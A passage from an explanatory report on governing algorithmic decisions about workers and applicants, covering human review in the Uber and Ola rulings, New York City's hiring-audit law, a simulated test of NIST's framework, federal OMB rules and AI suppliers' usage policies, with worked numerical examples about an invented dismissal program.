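Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments on various tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when they were worse. An employer should therefore find out how accurate its reviewers are without the program before relying on them to correct it.

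Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some cases, depending on the kind of explanation and how hard the task was. An explanation such as "late nine times" is probably most useful when the reviewer can check it against the door-entry data, and otherwise may only make the flag more persuasive.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

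Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions, in breach of the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions.

Uber answered that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the company said that its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings and to confirm or rule out fraud.

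De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that Uber described the team as specialised and said that both employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description, considered the process meaningful human intervention, and rejected the drivers' claim.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers, concluding that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* adds that the team worked remotely from Kraków, Poland, and that Uber had not made its members' qualifications and knowledge clear.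 The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The driver's deactivation message had also described the behaviour in question, while the other three messages gave no details.

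Uber's process looks quite good on paper, with written protocols and two reviewers who had to agree. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown what the Kraków team did, though they did not find that the team did nothing. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

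The court ruled on two related cases the same day, one about data that other Uber drivers had requested and one about Ola, a rival company. In the Ola case, which was more about disclosure than reviewers, three drivers wanted to know how the company used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of their earnings. The court ordered Ola to provide meaningful information about how it used both in automated decisions. It rejected both companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Metikoš explains that a company must disclose the factors it considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

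However, the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. The driver whom Uber interviewed therefore had no right to an explanation under this provision. Metikoš criticises the limit because software can be crucial to a decision even when a person makes it. A company that adds real reviewers improves its decisions but may have to give its workers less information.

Uber was slow to comply. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records another ruling against the company that October, with a penalty of €584,000.

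A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

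Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If people did review those cases, Uber again has to prove it, several years later.

### How many wrongful dismissals remain?

Suppose the invented employer from the earlier example drops its trained assessors and has ordinary managers review the program's 800 flags, of which 480 are wrong. If the managers reverse a share r of the wrong flags, then:

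wrongful dismissals = 480 × (1 − r)

Managers will also reverse some correct flags. If they uphold 90% of the correct flags, the rate used in the table, they dismiss 288 of the 320 poor performers the program found.

| Wrong flags reversed | Satisfactory staff dismissed | Total dismissed | Dismissals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 432 | 720 | 40% |
| 25% | 360 | 648 | 44% |
| 50% | 240 | 528 | 55% |
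| 80% | 96 | 384 | 75% |
| 90% | 48 | 336 | 86% |
| 95% | 24 | 312 | 92% |

In the top row, the managers reverse 10% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones. This saves 48 satisfactory employees, but reversing 10% of the flags at random would save about as many.

The managers would have to reverse more than 40% of the wrong flags to satisfy the finance director, and more than 94% to satisfy the personnel director. People who follow a program as closely as Wilson's participants did would fall far short of 94%.

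A high overall reversal rate is good evidence that reviewers do not simply obey the program, but not that their decisions are right. The assessors in the original example reversed 488 of the 800 flags and dismissed the other 312 people, 24 of them wrongly. Managers who reversed 488 flags at random would also dismiss 312 people, but about 187 of them would be satisfactory employees.

### How long would a real review take?

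At the pace of Wilson's experiment, about a minute per qualified candidate, one manager could review all 800 flags in a little over 13 hours.

A careful review might take five hours per flag: two to check the records, one to talk to the supervisor, one to hear the employee, and one to write down the reasons. For 800 flags, that comes to 4,000 hours, or a little over two people working full time for a year. An employer that bought the program to save managers' time may be reluctant to commit that many hours to review.

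The review is still worthwhile. If it reverses 95% of the wrong flags, it prevents 456 wrongful dismissals and takes less than nine hours for each one prevented. It also takes far less time than the 50,000 hours needed to give all 10,000 employees the same five-hour assessment. The program is useful for choosing which employees to assess, as long as the employer gives each of them the full five hours.

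### What an employer could record

The examples of the Allegheny staff and the interviewed Uber driver suggest that review is most likely to matter when the reviewer learns something that was not in the program's data. In a dismissal, that usually means talking to the employee, who may be the only person who knows that the low ratings came from the weeks when the checkout was broken.

Reviewers should probably also reach a provisional view before they see the score. Wilson's participants chose fairly evenly when they had no recommendation, though the experiment didn't test whether deciding first would have protected them once they saw one. Reviewers should still look at the score before making the final decision, because California's test includes analysing the output.

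An employer that wants to show that its review is real could record, for each flag:

- the reviewer's provisional view, with the time they wrote it down and the time they first saw the score
- the evidence they examined besides the program's output, and how long they spent on it
- what the employee told them, and what they checked as a result
- the decision and the reasons for it, including the reasons for agreeing with the program.

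Uber could have used records like these in Amsterdam. They show that a person did the work, but not how often that person was right.

To find that out, the employer could add, say, 50 test files to the queue, marked as flagged, for employees whose work trained assessors have already found satisfactory. Ideally, these would be employees whom the program wrongly flagged during testing, because typical satisfactory employees would be too easy to clear. The employer should warn reviewers that some files are tests, and somebody outside the review must remove those files before anyone acts on the decisions.

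If the reviewers clear 45 of the 50, the employer can estimate that they reverse 90% of wrong flags. With so few files, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79%, which would mean about 100 wrongful dismissals, to 96%, which would mean about 20. The personnel director would want a test with more files to narrow that range.

Someone also has to look at the decisions together, since individual reviewers cannot see a gap between groups. That person needs the authority to suspend the program. The legal definitions give reviewers authority only over the decision in front of them, so a manager could repeatedly overturn dismissals that were based on the sick-leave score but have no power to stop the company from using the score.

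## Do frameworks and audits change what organisations do?

An organisation can adopt a framework, carry out everything in it, and still harm as many people as before. In the dismissal example, the employer adopts NIST's framework when its directors agree to follow it, and carries out the framework's activities when it tests the program and documents the results. The outcome is how many satisfactory employees it dismisses. Researchers know much more about activities than about outcomes, because companies record what they did but rarely find out whom they wrongly dismissed.

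### A simulated test of NIST's framework

In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested NIST's framework in a simulated consumer lender. A language model, GPT-5.5, played the staff, and a language model also scored the answers. The results therefore show what a model writes when asked to apply the framework. Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge that the results do not predict how real staff would behave.

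The model played a senior executive, an executive in charge of one line of business, a middle manager, or the "system owner" who looks after the software. The lender used either a scoring model that estimates the risk of each loan or a large language model assistant that helps underwriters assess applications. Each simulated person faced one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, or staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. Simons and Broniatowski generated five answers for each of the 24 combinations, or 120 in total.

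They did not give credit for activity alone, such as a new dashboard or committee. An answer had "governance value" if the activity would help the lender see a problem, assign responsibility for it, or decide on a response and carry it out. To count as reducing risk, the answer also had to explain how the lender's action would make some harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible. But only 57 had governance value, and 22 plausibly reduced risk.

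| Answers with full credit | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Framework fits the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The framework fits the scoring model better than it fits the assistant because a lender can check and change the model's scores, error rates and cut-offs. Much of the assistant's risk comes from how underwriters use it. If the assistant's summary opens with a missed payment, the underwriter may read the rest of the file less generously, and the lender has no cut-off to adjust. Nineteen answers about the assistant had governance value even though the framework did not fully fit, but none of them received full credit for reducing risk. Neither did any of the 20 answers about underwriters who relied on the assistant too much.

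The simulated person's rank made an even bigger difference. All 30 of the senior executive's answers had governance value, compared with 18 of the line executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. This is partly because the scoring rewarded answers that connected a problem to someone with the power to act, and executives already have that power. But lacking that power is a real difficulty. The manager who keeps overturning dismissals based on the sick-leave score, but cannot stop the company from using it, is in the same position as the system owner.

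The experiment also had no comparison group. Every prompt included NIST's framework, so the results cannot show whether the model would have done worse without it.

### Counting adopters

Simons and Broniatowski cite Kolo's 2025 study of mid-sized companies as evidence that more organisations know about NIST's framework than adopt it. Adoption is hard to measure, though, because if companies were asked only whether they use the framework, those that follow a few of its subcategories would be counted the same as those that follow all of them.

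It would be more useful to ask whether a risk assessment has ever led the company to stop, delay or change a system. Littler found that 41% of employers limited AI's use for certain functions or decisions, which is closer to an answer, but a company can set such limits without consulting any framework.

The evidence is better in New York City, where Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates, so researchers can look for the audits and notices.

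### What employers did in New York

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

The rest may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers used the same program but one said its recruiters gave more weight to interviews, only the other would need an audit. Outsiders cannot check how an employer uses the software, so they cannot tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law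 did not apply to them.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Some employers did change their practices. One told the researchers it had chosen not to use its software for jobs in New York. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that other employers were avoiding such tools, although the city had not taken enforcement action against anyone. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. A recruiter may be more or less fair, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

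An employer with a bad audit has a reason not to publish it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit showing a large disparity would help the person bringing it. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had removed a report with impact ratios below 0.8, but could not establish why. (An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, so 0.8 is the four-fifths rule.)

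Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports researchers found were below 0.8. This could be because most hiring software passes the four-fifths rule, or because employers mostly published good results.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios, for different races, sexes and combinations of the two, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to put an audit among the 53%.

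Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a program selects 250 of 500 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the program rejected them, its selection rate for women would be 45 / 150 = 0.30, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

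Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits contained little or no information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when they have too few real records, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores, which show nothing about how a program treats people. Employers may also rely on an audit that combines data from several companies, even if little or none of it is their own.

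The researchers found 25 reports for 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the software and so no longer needed an audit.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, but state auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

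The department depended on complaints, but three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know enough to complain, because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the employer used software, let alone whether the software's score counted for more than the interview.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still chose the Comptroller's audit as one of three developments that show where regulation of AI in employment is heading.

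Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, and the law firm advises companies to inventory their employment decision tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

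A higher risk of penalties would probably lead more employers to publish audits. The direct effect on applicants would be smaller, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

### How an average can hide a disparity

A good impact ratio can also be misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Software from one vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the software recommended the ones whose results resembled those of people already in the job.

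Across all positions, it recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

The researchers then examined each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, Black applicants' selection rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the same disparity appeared in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications, and equal rates would have sent another 29,320 applications forward.

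A simplified calculation shows how the overall ratio can still look good. Suppose the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants in every position, but only 38% (an invented figure) of Black applicants in the affected ones. It would then have to recommend 57.6% of Black applicants in the other positions to produce their actual overall rate of 52.5%.

| Positions | Share of Black applications | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
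|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 26% | 38.0% | 58.3% | 0.65 |
| Others | 74% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 0.99 |
| All together | 100% | 52.5% | 58.3% | 0.90 |

The average can look even better if disparities run in opposite directions. In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a program that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The two effects may cancel out in the average, but members of that group who apply for finance jobs are still at a disadvantage.

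The same thing happens when an auditor combines data from different employers instead of different jobs. If all the affected positions in the table belonged to one employer, that employer's impact ratio would be 0.65, but an audit of the vendor's combined data would show 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example for Local Law 144 appears to merge data this way.

Pooling can also make a disparity appear where there is none. Suppose a program accepts 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the easier job but only 20 of 100 in group B do, the program accepts 68% of group A and 32% of group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1.

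Looking at each job separately avoids both mistakes, but it leaves fewer applicants in each comparison and requires hundreds of tests, some of which will show a disparity by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the share of positions that appeared to disadvantage Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

The study has other limits. It covers one vendor with an unusual method, and most applicants did not report their race. The researchers could not tell whether the recommended applicants would have been better at the job, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law. The data end before Local Law 144 took effect.

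The vendor, pymetrics, tried to remove bias from every model it built, and its own earlier research had found no worrying disparity in the combined results. Its efforts may have reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them, and the remaining ones did not show up in the company's overall figures.

Some harms do not show up in any single employer's audit, because each employer would see only one of an applicant's rejections. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent.

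Auditing the software alone can miss disparities too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A step-by-step audit nevertheless found five disparities, which arose from the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose, the software's filtering, manual shortlisting and employers' choices. One agency is too little evidence for the paper's claim that such hidden gaps are the norm in AI-assisted decisions. An audit of the dismissal program should cover the assessors' decisions as well as the flags.

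### Are frameworks useful before they reduce harm?

Supporters of frameworks can reply that expecting fewer harms straight away is too demanding. Simons and Broniatowski argue that better visibility, clearer responsibility and being more able to correct mistakes matter even before anyone can show that a risk has fallen. An employer that finds a forgotten scoring program while making an inventory has not yet helped any employee, but it had to find the program before it could fix it.

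The hiring research supports this reply. Bommasani and colleagues could find the disparities because pymetrics had kept detailed records and agreed to share them without having a veto over the results. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits because a law had made employers publish them.

However, visibility helps only if someone acts on what they see. Simons and Broniatowski warn that meetings, dashboards and documents are the easiest parts of a framework to adopt, while slowing a deployment or giving someone the power to stop it is harder. A company can do only the easy parts for years and still say it has adopted the framework.

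Poor audits can make problems harder to see. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the researchers could find no figures in the public version of the audit for the number of applicants in each group. An employer that believed the vendor would have less reason to run its own tests.

None of these studies links adopting a framework to fewer harms. Simons and Broniatowski's scorer judged only whether a reduction in risk was plausible. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

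Comparing companies that adopt a framework with companies that don't would not show whether the framework changes what they do, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt one. Adopters may also look harder for mistakes and so report more of them. An employer with many branches could run a better test by introducing the framework in randomly chosen branches first. Independent assessors who didn't know which branches had adopted it would then check a sample of dismissals from every branch and count how many of the dismissed employees had been doing satisfactory work.

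## Can guidance be written for particular uses?

No single limit suits every use of AI, but a regulator, an industry or a supplier can write rules for one use at a time. They can do this in at least five ways.

| Approach | What it adds to a general framework | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Actions and definitions suited to one sector, technology or use | Usually the organisation itself |
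| Minimum practices | Steps an organisation must take for named uses | The organisation and its supervisor |
| Permission before use | An outsider's decision on whether the system may operate | A regulator |
| Duty tied to the decision | Something the organisation owes the person affected | That person, regulators and courts |
| Supplier's usage policy | Conditions for using the supplier's AI | The supplier |

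### Profiles

A profile keeps NIST's four functions and explains what they involve in one setting. It identifies the subcategories that matter most there and adds definitions, examples and specific actions.

NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, shows what guidance for particular uses can add. According to its concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile is meant to help operators tell suppliers exactly what they need. The note lists requirements that matter more in a power station than in an office, including predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", meaning that performance declines gradually when conditions worsen. A water company could use such a profile to specify what a pump controller must do when a sensor fails. The note contains no numerical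 limits, and NIST is still asking operators how they use AI and where they lack guidance.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* for developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The profile is firmer than NIST's guidance because it marks some steps as minimum expectations. For example, developers should set risk thresholds, hire people to attack the model in search of dangerous capabilities, and check the results at each go/no-go decision. The developer still chooses most of the thresholds, and the group warns that the profile does not provide all the guidance that particular industries or applications may need.

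In 2023, NIST gave a "hiring profile" as an example of a profile someone could write. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a profile for hiring or dismissal. A Department of Labor official spoke in 2023 of creating a "risk management framework profile for automated employment decision tools". The closest result is the AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework of September 2024, which the department funded and the Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology published. It is based on NIST's framework and has ten focus areas, according to Proskauer's *DOL Issues Framework to Guide Employers Using AI Recruiting and Hiring Tools*. It concentrates on hiring, especially of people with disabilities, so it would be of limited help with dismissals.

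Profiles are usually as voluntary as the framework they adapt, which is the main objection to them. But a dismissal profile could be useful even without a limit on errors. It could include two steps that the invented employer had to work out for itself: having two assessors agree on who is below standard before testing anything, and reporting the share of flags that are correct instead of overall accuracy.

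### Minimum practices for named uses

The US government has stricter rules for its own agencies. On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, safety or access to employment.

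OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers the terms of federal employment, including "hiring or termination", performance management and recommendations for discipline. The list therefore includes dismissal, but only of federal employees. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so it would not cover a program that deducts ten points for each late arrival.

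For a high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, even if the vendor withholds the code, for example by submitting cases and observing the outputs
2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor the system for adverse effects
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
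7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment covers the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. A named official then signs to accept the risk, which NIST's framework does not require.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the AI, unless the use is a small, temporary pilot or is covered by a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB sets no minimum accuracy. Its memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a dismissed federal employee could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

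### When is a flag a "principal basis"?

Agencies can also avoid the seven practices by documenting that a use on the list does not meet the definition. For hiring, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advises in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) that AI generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. If officials sign off on outputs without examining the record, OPM considers the use high-impact.

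OPM's reasoning is a poor guide to which programs need testing, although it is a sensible account of who made a decision. Suppose a federal agency used the dismissal program as the invented employer does, with assessors who never see the scores. By OPM's reasoning, the assessors' work justifies each dismissal, so the program is probably not high-impact. But the program would still have chosen which 800 of 10,000 employees the assessors examined, and OMB's memorandum would not require anyone to check whether the program flags group B more often.

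In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomes the clearer instructions but similarly objects that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision and still fall outside the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, suggests an easier test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover the dismissal program, but it would also cover many trivial tools unless OMB kept the requirement that the decision itself be significant.

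OPM's exemption also depends on officials having time to review the evidence. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### What agencies did

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using high-impact AI that did not comply with them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

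The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its risk practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards.

The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified one. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Commerce (which NIST is part of), had not posted updated inventories.

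Agencies across the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classified roughly 430 of them (12%) as high-impact. They had presumed another 110 were high-impact but then decided they were not. Many of these decisions rested on the "principal basis" test. Some were probably right, since a program can fall into a listed category without much influence on anyone's rights, but outsiders have little to check the decisions against.

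The Department of Homeland Security has attracted the most criticism. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department avoids classifying tools as high-risk by pointing to the people who review their output. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that it has not met even the administration's minimal standards for transparency. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the department's updated policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the ban on prohibited uses.

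A deadline and a duty to stop seem to have had more effect than voluntary guidance usually does. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves, and it covers paperwork and withdrawn systems, not how many people the remaining systems harmed.

### Permission before use

Under OMB's memorandum, an agency judges its own systems. Saparning wants an outside authority to license each deployment and proposes scoring it from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In high-risk fields, a system would have to reach the minimum score on every dimension.

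For example, suppose the dismissal program scores 75 for risk, 80 for alignment, 55 for third-party effects, 90 for control and 85 for auditability, and every minimum is 70. Its average is 77, but the authority would refuse permission because the score for third-party effects is below the minimum. That score might reflect the gap between groups A and B.

The authority could also approve a system with conditions, such as a mandatory human veto. Certificates would expire, and the authority could revoke one after a serious incident or if the system changed.

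The proposal needs more work. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems with *high* scores so, read literally, it would be more likely to approve a more dangerous system. A high score is presumably meant to be good, but somebody would still have to explain how to turn a 5% rate of wrongful flags into a score out of 100.

Medical devices show how permission works in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Novel devices need more evidence. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without a specialist interpreting the pictures. Targets set before the trial required the software to detect the disease in more than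 85% of patients who had it and correctly rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who did not. It achieved about 87% and 91%, Abràmoff and colleagues reported that year.

The invented dismissal program has similar figures, catching 80% of poor performers and clearing 95% of satisfactory staff. But a wrong result from IDx-DR may mean an unnecessary visit to an eye doctor or a missed referral, while a wrong flag from the dismissal program could get someone fired, so a regulator of dismissal software could not simply adopt the FDA's numbers. The IDx-DR trial could also compare the software with experts' grading of retinal images, but there is no equally accepted reference for judging whether an employee is "below standard".

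The FDA authorises a product for an intended use, and thousands of clinics can then buy it, whereas Saparning would have the authority examine each deployment. This is more thorough, because the same dismissal program could be right about 40% of its flags at one employer and 80% at another. But it would create far more work for the authority, and employers might wait a long time for an answer.

Clearing programs by comparing them with older products would be quicker, but it would make the first decision very important. If a regulator accepted a program whose flags were right 40% of the time, later vendors could argue that they only had to match that rate.

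### A duty to give reasons

US credit law leaves lenders free to choose their software but requires them to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must generally notify them within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

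The duty indirectly limits which models a lender can use, because the lender can give the required reasons only if it can work out why its model refused someone. Colorado's 2026 act similarly attaches duties to individual decisions.

A lender can find the main reasons for denying credit by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. An employer could do the same with a dismissal score. Suppose employees need 60 points to avoid being flagged for dismissal, and one has 48.

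| Factor | This employee | Average of staff just above 60 | Average of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 18 | 22 | 33 |
| Output | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| Customer ratings | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | 79 |

The employee loses most on output (seven points) when compared with staff who only just passed, but most on attendance (15 points) when compared with all staff. An employer that gave only the main reason could therefore truthfully name either factor, and an employee who wanted to appeal would need different evidence for each. Listing all three factors avoids the problem here, but some programs have hundreds of inputs.

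A reason can be specific and accurate but still bad, as with the sick-leave score, and an employee can challenge it successfully only under other law.

### What AI suppliers allow

Companies that supply AI models also set conditions on their use. The OpenAI usage policies that took effect on October 29, 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, credit, housing and education.

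Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 15, 2025, treats employment decisions as a high-risk use. It requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone finalises the decision, and the customer to disclose its use of AI. These requirements apply only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses.

Anthropic's rule therefore demands more of the reviewer but probably covers fewer cases. Suppose the dismissal program's vendor uses a language model to summarise self-assessments for managers. With OpenAI's model, a person would have to review any resulting decision. With Anthropic's, the vendor could argue that the special requirements do not apply because the summaries go only to another business. Neither policy sets a minimum accuracy, and neither would cover the original program, because it is a statistical score that does not use either company's models.

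Suppliers can act faster than legislators and can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But they want to keep their customers, and they may not be able to see how a customer uses an output. Some managers in the ResumeTemplates.com survey let AI make lay-off decisions unsupervised. Any who did this with ChatGPT would have broken OpenAI's rule, but OpenAI probably noticed few of them. Suppliers can also change their policies at any time, so an employer should check the current text.

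### Asking whether to use AI at all

Most of these rules apply only once somebody wants to use a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a policy memo for US state governments, argues that too many leaders go straight to *how* to use AI. It recommends a consistent decision process that starts with whether AI is appropriate for the task, and offers states several ways to set one up. The ACLU asked NIST for something similar in 2022.

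OMB also has agencies compare a system's benefits with those of their existing process. But in the same memorandum, OMB tells them to be "forward-leaning" and remove barriers to AI, so an official may reasonably conclude that OMB expects the comparison to favor the system.

The problem with the federation's approach is that it provides questions but no standard for answering them. If the personnel director who wants the dismissal program also decides whether it is appropriate, the process may add nothing but a form to fill out. It would work better if someone with no stake in the purchase made the decision.

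### What specific rules cost

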